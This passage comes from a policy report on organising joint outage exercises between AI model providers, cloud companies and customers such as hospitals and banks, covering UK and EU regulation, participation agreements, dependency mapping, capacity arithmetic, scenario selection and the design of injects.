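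Companies that volunteer are likely to be those that keep their contact lists up to date, so an exercise made up only of volunteers will tend to overstate how well prepared companies are in general. The organiser also needs to recruit a few reluctant customers, if necessary by paying their costs.

### Who should organise it

Four kinds of organisation could plausibly bring the parties together:

| Organiser | Authority | Trust | Reach |
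|---|---|---|---|
| Large customer | Can make an exercise a condition of its own contracts | Suppliers want its business, but other customers may be its rivals | Its own suppliers and perhaps some of theirs |
| Industry body | Can invite, but rarely compel | Usually high among members, lower among suppliers outside the industry | Most of one industry |
| Regulator | Can require some organisations to take part | Companies may hold back in front of someone who can penalise them | One sector and, where the law allows, its main suppliers |
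| Government security agency | Usually has to rely on invitations | Depends on legal protection and on which other agencies see the results | Many sectors and foreign partners |

A large customer can probably set up an exercise fastest, since it needs to persuade only its own suppliers. But it will test what it needs, and a small customer might learn only that suppliers would serve it last.

In the UK's financial sector, an industry body and a regulator jointly lead CMORG, which ran the October 2026 cloud simulation. The group has about 25 members, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*. Its co-chairs come from UK Finance, the industry body, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The Bank and UK Finance jointly provide its project office. Work in its specialist groups is voluntary and its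 guidance is optional, so firms can take part without every suggestion becoming a rule. Some firms may still be guarded because a supervisor co-chairs the group.

This arrangement would suit AI well if the customers were all banks, but a bank, a hospital and a power company can all depend on the same AI model. josephtlucas doubts that AI needs separate arrangements, and expects those of finance, health care and other fields to adapt. That may be right about expertise, but if each industry organises its own exercise, none of the exercises will show which industry's customers the provider would help first. A security agency can bring the industries together, as CISA did in Cyber Storm IX. The best arrangement for AI is probably for such an agency to convene the exercise and for industry bodies to choose which customers take part.

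### Choice or compulsion

The main argument for voluntary participation is that an exercise is useful only if people admit what they don't know, and nobody can order a company to be frank. A supplier forced to take part can send its lawyers, push for an easy scenario and produce a report that finds no problems. Compulsion also costs money, and suppliers urged the UK regulators to rely as far as possible on existing certificates and tests.

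Frankness among participants does little good if the weakest supplier doesn't take part. Firms may also feel pressure to join schemes in finance that are formally voluntary. The Bank of England invites firms to join its cyber and operational stress test, and a bank may find it hard to refuse an invitation from its own supervisor. Most model providers have no such supervisor, so banks' willingness to take part is weak evidence that model providers would do the same.

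The argument for making exercises compulsory is that a model provider would bear only part of the loss if a shared service shut down, so it will probably choose to rehearse less than its customers and the public would want. The European Central Bank found that AI could expose financial institutions to shared risks even when they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). UK Finance reports a similar concern from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which warned that the precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once.

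Compulsion can make organisations attend an exercise but not do much more, and it gets weaker across borders. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that EU regulators might have limited control over cloud providers even though their list of third-party providers includes some EU subsidiaries. The UK has also designated regional companies, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations and Google Cloud EMEA. But an exercise may need engineers in another country who work for a different company in the same group.

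The UK regulators compromised by requiring the supplier to hold the exercise but letting its customers choose whether to take part. Three respondents wanted to compel the customers as well, and one of them argued that regulators would never see the risks to the whole system if suppliers had to rely on volunteers. The regulators declined "for the time being", but pointed out that taking part is consistent with a firm's existing duties and in its own interest. Compelling only the supplier seems about right, since nobody can stand in for the cloud company the way one bank can stand in for another.

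### What UK law requires

The FCA's *CTPS 5.3 Incident management playbook exercise* (2025) requires a critical third party to hold its first playbook exercise within 12 months of designation and another at least every two years. The regulators had proposed annual exercises but relaxed the timetable to save resources and make it easier for customers to join. The third party chooses the format after discussing it with the participants and the regulators, so a tabletop exercise could be enough.

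Suppliers must also run scenario tests at least once a year, but their customers don't have to take part. These tests check whether a supplier can keep each of its most important services within a "maximum tolerable level of disruption" that it sets for itself. In their draft guidance, the regulators expected suppliers to take account of their customers' impact tolerances when setting this limit, but they dropped that expectation. A cloud company could therefore restore a service within its own eight-hour limit, but too late for a bank that can tolerate only four hours of disruption. A joint exercise is a good way to discover this mismatch.

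The regulators may observe an exercise if they give the supplier notice, and may invite foreign authorities or regulators from other industries. Inviting them could spare a global cloud company some duplicate exercises. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026) reported that British and EU regulators also agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing these suppliers.

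The Treasury decides which suppliers the rules cover. It first designated four companies belonging to Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, with effect from 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Their first playbook exercises are therefore due by July 2027. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

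### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, puts most of the testing duties on financial firms. Most must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Firms that the authorities select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, a simulated attack on live systems, at least every three years. Their contracts with technology suppliers that support those functions must require the suppliers to cooperate.

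Article 26 of DORA allows financial firms to pool these simulated attacks, so a cloud company can undergo one instead of dozens. If a test for one bank could harm a supplier's other customers or expose their data, the bank and the supplier can agree on a joint test for several firms. The supplier hires an outside tester, and one of the firms directs the work.

A pooled test can show whether an intruder gets in and whether anyone notices, but it reveals much less about how bank staff would keep working if a model were unavailable for two days. DORA has no equivalent of the UK duty to rehearse a playbook with customers. It allows the EU's financial authorities to develop crisis exercises across the financial sector but doesn't require them to. The text also refers to cyberattack scenarios, so an ordinary outage like those of September and November 2026 might not qualify.

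EU regulators can also designate critical suppliers, and they named 19 in November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they drew on the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Tata Consultancy Services. For each supplier, a lead overseer can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations, and DORA provides for fines in some circumstances. An overseer could presumably recommend a joint exercise, but a recommendation is weaker than a rule with a deadline.

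### Where the rules leave AI suppliers out

Neither list includes a dedicated model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. This is a little surprising in the UK, where the first designations followed a major cloud outage and a parliamentary report on AI in financial services, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Google and Microsoft also develop models, but the UK regime covers only the services the financial system depends on, so designating a cloud business doesn't automatically bring in every AI product it sells.

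That may change in the EU. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The officials gave no timetable. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime. One reason may be that answering to one overseer could be easier than answering separate questions from hundreds of banks.

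Until then, regulators can reach some model providers indirectly. UK rules require a critical third party to manage risks from any supplier that is essential to one of its most important services. If a designated cloud company sold banks such a service and built it on another company's model, the model provider could count as an essential supplier. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) suggests that EU regulators could watch suppliers' suppliers more closely by checking how designated companies subcontract. Neither approach would require the model provider itself to take part in an exercise.

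The biggest gap is outside finance. A hospital gets no help from either regime, even if it uses the same model in the same data centre as a bank.

### Competition law, liability and the duty to report

Lawyers may advise willing companies not to take part, partly because of competition law. Rivals can usually rehearse an emergency together, but discussing prices, unsold capacity or future plans is risky. A hardware shortage is an especially awkward scenario because discussing who should get the remaining chips can look like an agreement to divide up customers. DORA lets financial firms exchange information about cyber threats, provided they respect competition guidelines. A cautious organiser would have each provider give its capacity figures privately to the control team, which could tell the players only what they need for the scenario.

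Liability is harder to deal with when designing an exercise. Suppose an engineer says during an exercise that the backup system hasn't worked since spring. Six months later the backup fails in a real outage, and a customer's lawyers ask for the notes. A company that foresees this may let its staff say only what its lawyers have approved, which would keep the exercise from revealing such problems.

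The US government made this problem worse in 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismantled the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which had given companies and officials a formal setting in which to discuss threats. Its successor is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). According to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, it will run for an initial two years and include councils for individual sectors, for problems that several sectors share, for regions and for industries that don't fit the usual sectors. AI could fit well into this last group.

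The new charter omits the liability protections that CIPAC gave participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Those protections had made executives confident that they could discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory trouble. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security warnings, said the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

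Weiss speaks for organisations that would benefit from more legal protection, and some companies might stay silent even with it. Still, he has a good point about timing. Companies now have somewhere to meet but less legal protection than before, and a model provider joining for the first time hasn't had years to build trust with the others.

The remaining fear is that an exercise will trigger a duty to report. A simulated outage is not an incident, but staff may find a real intruder during the exercise, or a live failover test may bring down a real service. The UK regulators first proposed that critical third parties report events with the potential to cause disruption. Six respondents complained that this would produce far too many reports, and the final definition covers only events that actually affect the supplier's services or operations. The regulators still expect to hear about events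 that are highly likely to affect them. A supplier might therefore need to report a serious weakness found in an exercise, and the parties should decide beforehand who will make that judgement.

### The participation agreement

A written agreement can settle many of these worries before anyone invites the engineers. There doesn't seem to be a published standard agreement for AI exercises, but the UK rules and the problems above suggest what such an agreement needs to include.

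The scope clause should name the organisations, services, format and dates, and list any systems that nobody may touch. It should state the questions the exercise is meant to answer, which would meet the objection to "information sharing" as a goal. It should also rule out prices, sales plans and other topics that competitors must not discuss. Customers need to know how much work they are taking on. The UK regulators' minimum is to attend, consider the quality and timeliness of the supplier's information and support, and suggest improvements. That is enough for a small firm, though a large bank can do more.

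Under the confidentiality clause, participants should use invented or anonymised records and tell each other only what the scenario requires. The clause should specify who keeps the notes and when they will destroy them. It must also allow any reports that the law requires. As part of a private contract, the clause generally can't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over documents.

The clause on the use of results has to protect both sides. A customer shouldn't use an admission made in the exercise to demand a discount, and the supplier shouldn't tell its sales staff which customers have no fallback or advertise the exercise as proof of reliability. One respondent to the UK consultation warned that firms might interpret the same exercise differently and leave the supplier without a clear plan. The agreement could have a neutral coordinator combine everyone's comments into a single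 list of repairs, and it should say who will see that list. In the UK, the supplier has to send the regulators a report as soon as practicable and should update them on any changes within six months. The report is also part of an annual self-assessment that goes to the supplier's financial customers, although the supplier can remove sensitive details. Participants should know this before they speak, and any wider publication needs separate consent.

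Each organisation can pay for its own staff, and the supplier can pay for the shared work, since it learns from every customer. Small customers may need a subsidy, because otherwise only companies that can afford the exercise will take part. If the exercise includes a live test, the agreement should also cover who pays for any damage to a real service.

Finally, every participant needs the right to leave the exercise or stop it altogether. A hospital must be able to leave at once, without asking permission, if a real emergency needs its staff. Any participant should also be able to halt the whole exercise when it sees danger to a real service, using an agreed phrase that nobody could mistake for part of the scenario. The control team then tells everyone that the exercise has ended, asks each organisation to confirm, and checks that any systems in the test are back to normal. A supplier could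 abuse this right to escape an exercise that is going badly, so the agreement should require whoever stops the exercise to give a reason afterwards. The organiser should record that reason in the after-action report, the written account of what happened, what failed and what the participants will change.

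## Mapping shared dependencies and choosing a scenario

Once the organisations have agreed to rehearse together, they have to choose which failure to simulate. To choose well, they need to know what the service depends on, especially where the normal route and the fallback share a dependency.

### Starting from what people need

A dependency map should start with what the user needs, not with a list of suppliers. A doctor in an emergency department needs a patient's allergies, medicines and recent history within minutes, and the AI summary is only one way to get them, so other sources can serve as fallbacks. In 2022 the Bank of England asked firms to model a disruption to data integrity in a UK retail payments scheme. It found that firms needed to plan how to reduce the effects, for instance by providing credit, as well as other ways to deliver the payment. Similarly, a printed list of allergies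 might help a hospital more than a second AI model, at least for the first hour.

From there the mappers trace a request down to the hardware, through the normal route and the fallback. They also trace the tools that staff would use to switch between the two, since those tools may sit in the region that has failed. At each layer they look for anything that appears twice.

| Layer | What to record | How two routes can share it |
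|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and who can change it | Two software companies build on the same model |
| Gateway | Any program that directs requests to one provider or another | Both routes pass through it |
| Model provider | Who runs the model, which may not be its developer | A cloud company resells the same provider's model |
| Cloud region | Sites that normally serve the requests, and sites that could | Competing providers rent space in one region |
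| Identity system | What checks the logins of staff and programs | One login service guards the main tool and the fallback |
| Network | Cables, telecoms companies and address directories | Two contracts use the same cable |
| Chips and spare parts | Chip type, stock of spares and who can fit them | Two clouds wait for parts from the same factory |

The gateway is easy to forget because companies often install it to make a service more reliable. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a fault in which two simultaneous requests from one conversation overwrote each other's record. Parts of the conversation were lost, but the system reported every request as successful. The catalogue has only five failures, three of them from one product's public bug reports, so it can't show how common such faults are.

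Mappers should also find out where conversations are stored. In Pandey and Singh's *ContinuityBench* (2026), a program forced 750 switches between providers. The new model could use earlier facts 99.2% of the time when it received the whole conversation, but almost never when it received only the latest message. The second result was inevitable, and it may be unfair to commercial gateways, because the paper describes them as resending the original request, which often contains the whole conversation. Both researchers also work for Metriqual, which runs its own gateway. Still, a bank should check this for its card-dispute assistant, because customers might otherwise have to start again. The hospital has less to lose because its summaries are single requests.

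The mappers can stop tracing where two routes meet, because both routes depend on everything below that point. They can also stop at anything no participant could influence. A hospital doesn't need the name of a chip factory, but the cloud company may need it to order spares.

### What suppliers won't disclose

Many customers will struggle to map their dependencies once they reach the cloud region. Even UK financial firms, which have a legal duty to map what their important services depend on, often know little about the AI they buy. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority, covers this problem. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. A Chinese news report,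 *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), says that only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. The roughly 100 firms that completed the survey were rating themselves, so the 24% may be too high.

Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that these firms reported. An earlier round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that the top three made up 73% of reported cloud providers but only 44% of model providers. A firm looking for a second model therefore had more choice than one looking for a second cloud, but its two models could easily run on the same cloud.

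Public documents fill some of the gaps. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other documents. They started from 36 model providers and found about 9,700 organisations. Anyone can search the results and learn, for example, that ByteDance has access to OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in every detail, found one with the wrong status and could not check the sources of the other four.

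That is reassuring about the relationships in the database, but it doesn't show how many are missing. Private deals are absent, and coverage is best for the large model providers. The hospital also can't learn from a press release about a cloud contract which region serves its requests, or whether the provider could manage without that cloud.

A model provider that refuses to list its data centres may still be willing to answer a narrower question, such as whether losing any one of them would stop both its main service and its backup. The control team can also collect site lists from competing providers in confidence, as it does with capacity figures, and tell customers only whether the sites overlap. Customers can ask for a contract clause that requires notice of a new model version or cloud. Sending the same test requests every hour will catch some unannounced changes.

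Whatever remains unknown should go on the map as shared. This is pessimistic, but a supplier that objects can correct the map by disclosing more. No customer can see how many others depend on the same supplier, so somebody needs to look across the whole sector. In UK finance, the AI Consortium, a group of public and private organisations, is working on the risks of relying on a few model providers, according to the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

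### The AI Resilience Framework

A map of a large hospital or bank could have hundreds of entries, and the organisers need to know which ones deserve an exercise. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, proposes a method called the AI Resilience Framework, which has five steps:

1. List the AI components behind each important service, including those hidden inside purchased products.
2. Sort each component by how critical it is and how easily the firm could manage without it. A component is "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort and time. It is "degradable" if the service could use a reduced or manual method within its impact tolerance, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback.
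3. Extend the impact tolerance to wrong answers as well as missing ones, and decide beforehand how bad the answers must get before the service counts as failed.
4. Give each fallback the staff and practice it needs. Shelby argues that a fallback which exists only on paper is not a control.
5. Add up everything that depends on each model provider, since several minor uses may together make one provider critical.

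The second step produces four tiers. Tier 1 holds critical components with no fallback, which the firm should try to redesign. Tier 2 holds critical components with a fallback, which the firm should rehearse. Tier 3 holds less critical components that have no replacement. They get their own tier because people may gradually come to rely on them for more important work. Tier 4 holds less critical components that are easy to replace, which need only routine checks.

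A bank's customer-service assistant belongs in Tier 2 as long as the bank keeps a staffed contact centre that could take the calls. If the bank then cuts the contact centre, the assistant moves towards Tier 1 even though its software hasn't changed.

The framework works fairly well on the hospital's record summaries. They are critical, but doctors can read the full records themselves, which suggests Tier 2. The fourth step is to check whether the hospital has enough doctors to do this. If reading a record takes 15 minutes, replacing 40 summaries an hour would occupy ten doctors full time. A hospital that can't spare them has what Shelby calls a fictional fallback, and unless it has another model ready, the summaries belong in Tier 1.

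The third step takes more work than it sounds. Shelby wants firms to detect a failing service before their customers do. The earlier fault left an allergy out of one summary in 50. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the hospital must check 149 summaries, about 15% of a day's output. The chance that none of them shows the fault is then 0.98 to the power of 149, or just under 5%. Automatic tests on fixed records take less work, but they find only the kinds of error that somebody thought to test for.

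Shelby doesn't assign a tier to less critical components that are degradable, though Tier 4 seems the natural place for them. It is also unclear whether two firms would put the same component in the same tier, since Shelby's examples are all invented.

A more serious problem is that each firm sorts its own components as if it were the only one affected. Shelby acknowledges that a single firm can't see how many others share its dependency. The first and fifth steps also concentrate on AI components and model providers, when the shared weakness may be in the cloud services they rely on.

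### Two providers and one cloud

Suppose the hospital signs up a second model provider. Each provider has faults of its own that stop its service 0.5% of the time, and these faults are independent. Both providers run in the same cloud, which fails 0.2% of the time and takes both down with it. The hospital loses both whenever the cloud fails, and also when the cloud is working but both providers happen to have faults at once:

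0.002 + 0.998 × 0.005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.002025

Both are therefore down about 0.2025% of the time, or 17.7 hours a year.

A buyer who didn't know that the two providers shared a cloud would see only that each was down about 0.699% of the time. Treating the outages as independent, the buyer would square that figure and expect both to be down at once for about 26 minutes a year. The true figure is about 41 times as high.

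A third provider in the same cloud would save only about 13 minutes a year. Moving the second provider to an independent, equally reliable cloud would cut the total from 17.7 hours to the 26 minutes the buyer expected. In Shelby's terms, the hospital's model was substitutable but its cloud was irreducible.

The same calculation also helps when suppliers disclose nothing. If a year of outage records shows that two such providers were down together for 18 hours, rather than the 26 minutes expected if their outages were independent, the outages are probably linked. The link may not be a shared cloud, because customers switching away from one provider can overload the other.

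Annual averages can also mislead because they don't show how long each failure lasts. A cloud that fails 0.2% of the time might be down for three minutes a day, or for just over seven days once every ten years. A hospital with an impact tolerance of six hours could withstand the daily outages but not the seven-day one. The scenario should therefore specify the length of the failure.

### When everyone switches at once

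A fallback on a separate cloud may still lack the capacity to take on displaced load. Suppose three providers carry 40, 35 and 25 units of load, and each has spare capacity equal to 20% of its own load. If the largest fails, the other two can absorb 7 and 5 units, which leaves 28 of the 40 displaced units, or 70%, unserved. If every displaced customer had listed its model as substitutable, most of them would have been wrong.

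To cover the whole loss, the remaining two would need 40 spare units on top of the 60 they normally carry, a reserve of 67%. Few companies would want to leave so many expensive chips idle. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) found that Microsoft ended many of its serious AI incidents by rerouting traffic, rebalancing machines or adding capacity. That works when one part of a system fails and the rest has spare capacity, but a surge uses up that spare capacity.

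Refused requests add to the load because programs usually send them again. If each is repeated twice, the 28 unserved units become 84 units of traffic. In one of Pandey and Singh's stress tests, 100 programs retried at the same fixed interval after a brief fault, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The standard fix is for each program to wait longer after every refusal and add a random delay, so that they don't all retry at once. This stops retries from prolonging a short fault, but it doesn't supply the missing 28 units of capacity.

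Throttling, which limits how many requests each customer may send, spreads the shortage. The two providers still running can together serve 72 units against a demand of 100, so a uniform limit would give everyone 72% of their normal use. It would also take capacity from those providers' existing customers, whose contracts may forbid it.

A priority list changes who gets served. Suppose 10 of the 40 displaced units are urgent. If the surviving providers accept requests in order of arrival, only about 3 urgent units are served, but with a priority list all 10 are. However, a provider rarely knows what a request is for, and every customer has a reason to call its own work urgent. The parties therefore need to agree on the list beforehand, and somebody has to check customers' claims of urgency.

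Customers who reserve capacity pay in advance for guaranteed access to it. If the hospital reserves one of the existing 12 spare units, it is safer, but only 11 remain for everyone else. The total grows only if the hospital's payment funds additional machines. An exercise should establish whether the hospital has reserved existing machines or funded new ones, and whether they are in a different cloud from the one it normally uses.

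### Five kinds of scenario

| Scenario | Layer it tests | Time scale | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a cloud region | Cloud, identity system and network | Lost in minutes, restored in days or weeks | Whether to move everything elsewhere before knowing how long the failure will last |
| Faulty model update | Model version and quality checks | Days or weeks to notice, perhaps hours to reverse | Whether to stop a service that appears to work |
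| Precautionary withdrawal of a model | Model provider and contracts | Little or no notice, with no known end | For the provider, which uses to keep going; for customers, whether to wait or switch |
| Hardware defect or halted deliveries | Chips and spare parts | Hours or days for a defect, months for deliveries | Who gets the remaining capacity |
| Simultaneous AI-assisted attacks | Security teams and shared software | Hours | Whom to help first, and whether to install a fix before testing it |

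The loss of a region is probably the best first exercise for organisations that have never rehearsed together, because it tests whether routes that look separate are in fact separate. Participants may want to wait an hour for better information before moving, but if moving takes five hours and the impact tolerance is six, that hour uses up the whole margin.

In the faulty update scenario, the hospital has to persuade the provider that something is wrong while the provider's monitoring looks normal. This seems realistic, since Ranganathan and his colleagues reported that Microsoft's systems automatically detected only about 74% of its high-severity incidents. A gradual loss of quality might never have been recorded as a high-severity incident. The organisers should decide how much evidence the hospital receives and when, because three bad summaries may convince a worried doctor but not an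 engineer.

A precautionary withdrawal is awkward because the supplier may be acting responsibly. Switching a model off for everyone is the quickest way to contain a danger, but it also cuts off uses that the danger doesn't affect. The supplier and its customers can discuss beforehand whether emergency summaries could keep running with tighter limits.

The hardware scenario combines two very different problems, faulty chips and a halt in deliveries. A faulty type of chip may produce wrong results without reporting an error, and it will do so in every cloud that uses it, so moving to another cloud may not help. A halt in deliveries has no obvious effect at first. Suppose a provider has 20% more capacity than it needs, loses 1% of its chips each month and can't replace them. Its spare capacity will last about 18 months if demand stays flat, but less than five if demand grows by 3% a month.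 In this example, growth in demand matters more than broken chips, and an exercise that leaves it out will make the provider look far safer than it is.

An attack scenario can test how firms handle urgent software fixes even if no attack succeeds. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), firms will need faster and more frequent fixes however well they defend themselves, which will also lead to more errors and outages. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. British regulators have also warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). In an exercise, a cloud company might have to choose between leaving a known flaw open overnight and installing a barely tested fix on machines that serve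 thousands of customers. If the fix fails, those customers may all ask for help at once, and the Bank warns that suppliers may be unable to support everyone.

### Severe but plausible

UK rules require financial firms to stay within their impact tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. This is a good standard for AI exercises too, although organisers have to work out what it means for their own service.

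Severity is the easier part to judge. A scenario is severe enough when the service would exceed its impact tolerance if the fallback failed. A 20-minute outage is too mild for the hospital, whose impact tolerance is six hours.

For a scenario to be plausible, the organisers should be able to use the map or a past incident to explain how each step leads to the next. It shouldn't depend on unrelated faults happening at the same time. In the earlier example, the hospital could lose both model providers because each had its own fault at the same moment, or because their shared cloud failed. The effect on the hospital is the same, but simultaneous separate faults account for 13 minutes a year and cloud failures for 17.5 hours, about 80 times as much, so the organisers should choose the cloud failure.

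Past incidents are better evidence that something can happen than that it can't. In the Microsoft data, about 60% of incidents came from failures in the software that runs the models, and about 40% of those were timeouts. Organisers who chose scenarios by frequency alone would keep rehearsing timeouts, which the provider's engineers already handle often. In January 2026, they would probably also have left out drone strikes on data centres.

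The Bank of England also says that frontier AI may raise the bar for severe but plausible scenarios by making faster, larger and more closely linked disruptions credible. Simultaneous attacks on ten banks might have seemed far-fetched when an organiser last reviewed its scenarios, so it has reason to review them again.

Several scenarios will usually be suitable. The organisers should prefer one that forces at least two organisations to make a decision together, since each organisation can rehearse the others on its own. They can also ask every participant privately how long recovery would take in each scenario. If a hospital expects two hours and its model provider expects two days, that scenario is worth running even if another looks more dramatic.

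For the hospital, this probably means the loss of a cloud region if both its model providers use the same one, or a faulty update if they don't. Halted deliveries would not threaten its six-hour limit for months, so a tabletop exercise is enough for that scenario. Later rounds can cover what the first left out. The Bank of England's stress tests, for example, covered damaged payments data in 2022, wholesale financial services in 2024 and the loss of a cloud provider in 2026.

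### How a scenario can flatter its authors

The people who choose a scenario often have a stake in the result. A cloud company may suggest a faulty model, a model provider may suggest a cloud failure, and a security team may propose the attack it has spent the past year preparing for. Each scenario is reasonable, but each lets the people who proposed it help with the problem rather than be the source of it.

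Smaller assumptions can make an exercise just as easy. If the organisers announce in the opening message that a region has failed, participants don't have to work out what is wrong. If the organisers assume that the fallback has spare capacity, they turn the 70% shortfall in the surge example into a complete success. Relying on a supplier's own diagram of its systems can also make the exercise easier, because the scenario will miss whatever the supplier has overlooked.

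An extreme scenario can also hide weak plans. If the cloud, power and telephones all fail at once, everyone does badly, and the exercise doesn't show whose plans are weaker. Participants may leave impressed by the size of the threat without having found anything they could fix soon.

Organisers can guard against this by letting someone who neither runs nor sells the service make the final choice of scenario from the map. Customers and suppliers can each nominate the failure on the other's side that worries them most. Before the exercise, the organisers should write down every assumption that makes the task easier, such as a quiet hour, a known cause or a fallback that no one else is using, and reverse at least one.

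## Designing and running the end-to-end simulation

Once the organisers have a scenario, they can rehearse it in several forms, and they should usually begin with the least realistic one.

### From the meeting room to the live system

The software supplier and the model provider can use a tabletop exercise to settle which of them decides when to switch models. If they leave this until the functional exercise, 50 people might wait while they argue about it. Settling it first means the functional exercise can test whether the messages arrive and the fallback starts. A live failover test should wait until staff have switched to the fallback and back again on a practice copy.

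The cost rises at each step. The budget below is invented. It covers five organisations and values one person's day at £600.

| Step | Planning | Staff on the day | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 15 person-days | 20 people for half a day | None | £15,000 |
| Functional exercise | 60 person-days | 50 people for a day | £14,000 for a practice copy of the systems | £80,000 |
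| Live failover test | 90 person-days | 30 people for a day | £28,000 for spare computing capacity | £100,000 |

The live test could also cause an outage, and the budget doesn't include that risk. For example, a 1% chance of an outage costing £2 million would add £20,000 to the test's expected cost. Customers who never agreed to the test may have to pay for the outage.

Real exercises differ even more in size. The first American AI tabletop exercise took about 200 hours of participants' time in total. Cyber Storm IX would have taken almost 53,000 hours if all 2,200 participants had played for three eight-hour days.

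Many organisations that start small may never go further. A good discussion leaves people feeling prepared, which makes the functional exercise easy to postpone. The organisers can make postponement harder by putting the dates of both exercises in the participation agreement.

### Objectives and roles

The participation agreement states the questions the exercise should answer, such as "Can the software supplier's duty manager approve a switch without finding a director?" An evaluator must be able to answer each one from the record of the day. Two or three questions are enough for a first exercise, and each needs at least one inject that will produce an answer.

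| Role | Knows the scenario? | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise director | Yes | Leads the control team and decides when to release injects, pause or stop |
| Safety lead | Yes | Watches for harm to real services and can stop the exercise without asking the director |
| Simulation cell | Yes | Plays customers, journalists and organisations that are absent |
| Informed contact | Yes | Links one participating organisation to the control team |
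| Evaluator | Yes | Records times, messages and decisions, and rates them |
| Player | No | Does the job that he or she would do in a real failure |

Every organisation needs an informed contact, a member of its own staff who knows the plan and doesn't take part. Before the exercise, this person checks that the injects use the right names, systems and telephone numbers, and warns the few managers who might otherwise call the police. During the exercise, the contact tells the control team what is happening in the room and whether a new alarm is real or part of the simulation.

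In a small organisation, the person who knows most about the AI tool is usually the wrong choice for informed contact, because the players will need that person's help. A manager from a neighbouring team is often better. Informed contacts may also be tempted to help their colleagues. One who asks "Has anybody checked the shared inbox?" could save the organisation 20 minutes and hide the problem the exercise was meant to find. An evaluator from another organisation is more likely to write the remark down.

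### Writing the injects

The control team works from a timed list of injects. Each entry specifies when to send the message, who appears to have sent it, who receives it and by what channel. It also gives the exact wording, the objective the inject serves and the action the control team expects.

A joint exercise needs one more column, for what to do if the expected action doesn't happen. If the model provider forgets to warn its customers, those customers could sit idle all morning. The control team might therefore set a 10:15 deadline for the warning and, if the provider misses it, send the warning in the provider's name. The evaluators must record that the provider didn't send it, or the after-action report will wrongly credit the provider with the warning.

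Real alerts are the best models for the wording of simulated ones. *Resolved* (2026), a page on a Nevada university website, reproduces alerts from an outage at the HR and payroll company Workday on 24 August 2026. In the first alert, Workday reported an intermittent interruption at one data centre and said it was trying to repair the service in place while preparing to move to its standby disaster recovery systems. At 8:10 a.m. Pacific Time, it told customers that they could log in again but that search was still failing intermittently, and promised another update by 8:40.

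The real messages are harder to act on than the "service is down" and "service is back" that an organiser inventing an outage would probably have written. A hospital that received the real ones would have to decide whether a service without reliable search was good enough to use, and whether to start moving to a fallback that it might not need half an hour later.

Some organisations will decline to take part, and the simulation cell has to play them. Whoever plays a chip supplier should have a fact sheet drawn from the real contract and past correspondence, and should promise to call back when a question goes beyond it. The easiest mistake is to be too helpful, for example by answering immediately when the real supplier's last ten replies to urgent requests took between 20 minutes and three hours. The control team can pick one of those ten delays at random. Even then, the exercise shows only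 how participants dealt with an imagined supplier, and the after-action report should make that clear.

### Injects that follow the players

Organisers who use a fixed list of injects assume that players will be ready for each one when it arrives. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (Parenthoën, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a French protocol, RéSISTeCC, in which the organisers change the list during play. The protocol was developed through 28 exercises with local authorities, fire services, companies, care homes and hospitals that had little experience of cyberattacks.

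The current version takes about seven hours. The organisers interview the organisation beforehand and adapt the scenario to its work. The exercise begins with the organisation's technical staff spending 45 minutes learning a simulated computer network, which one of the organisers then attacks. Managers join when the attack begins to affect the organisation's services, and the two groups have to coordinate. If a simulated service fails, an organiser can phone in as a user who cannot work, so that the managers' problems match what the technical staff see.

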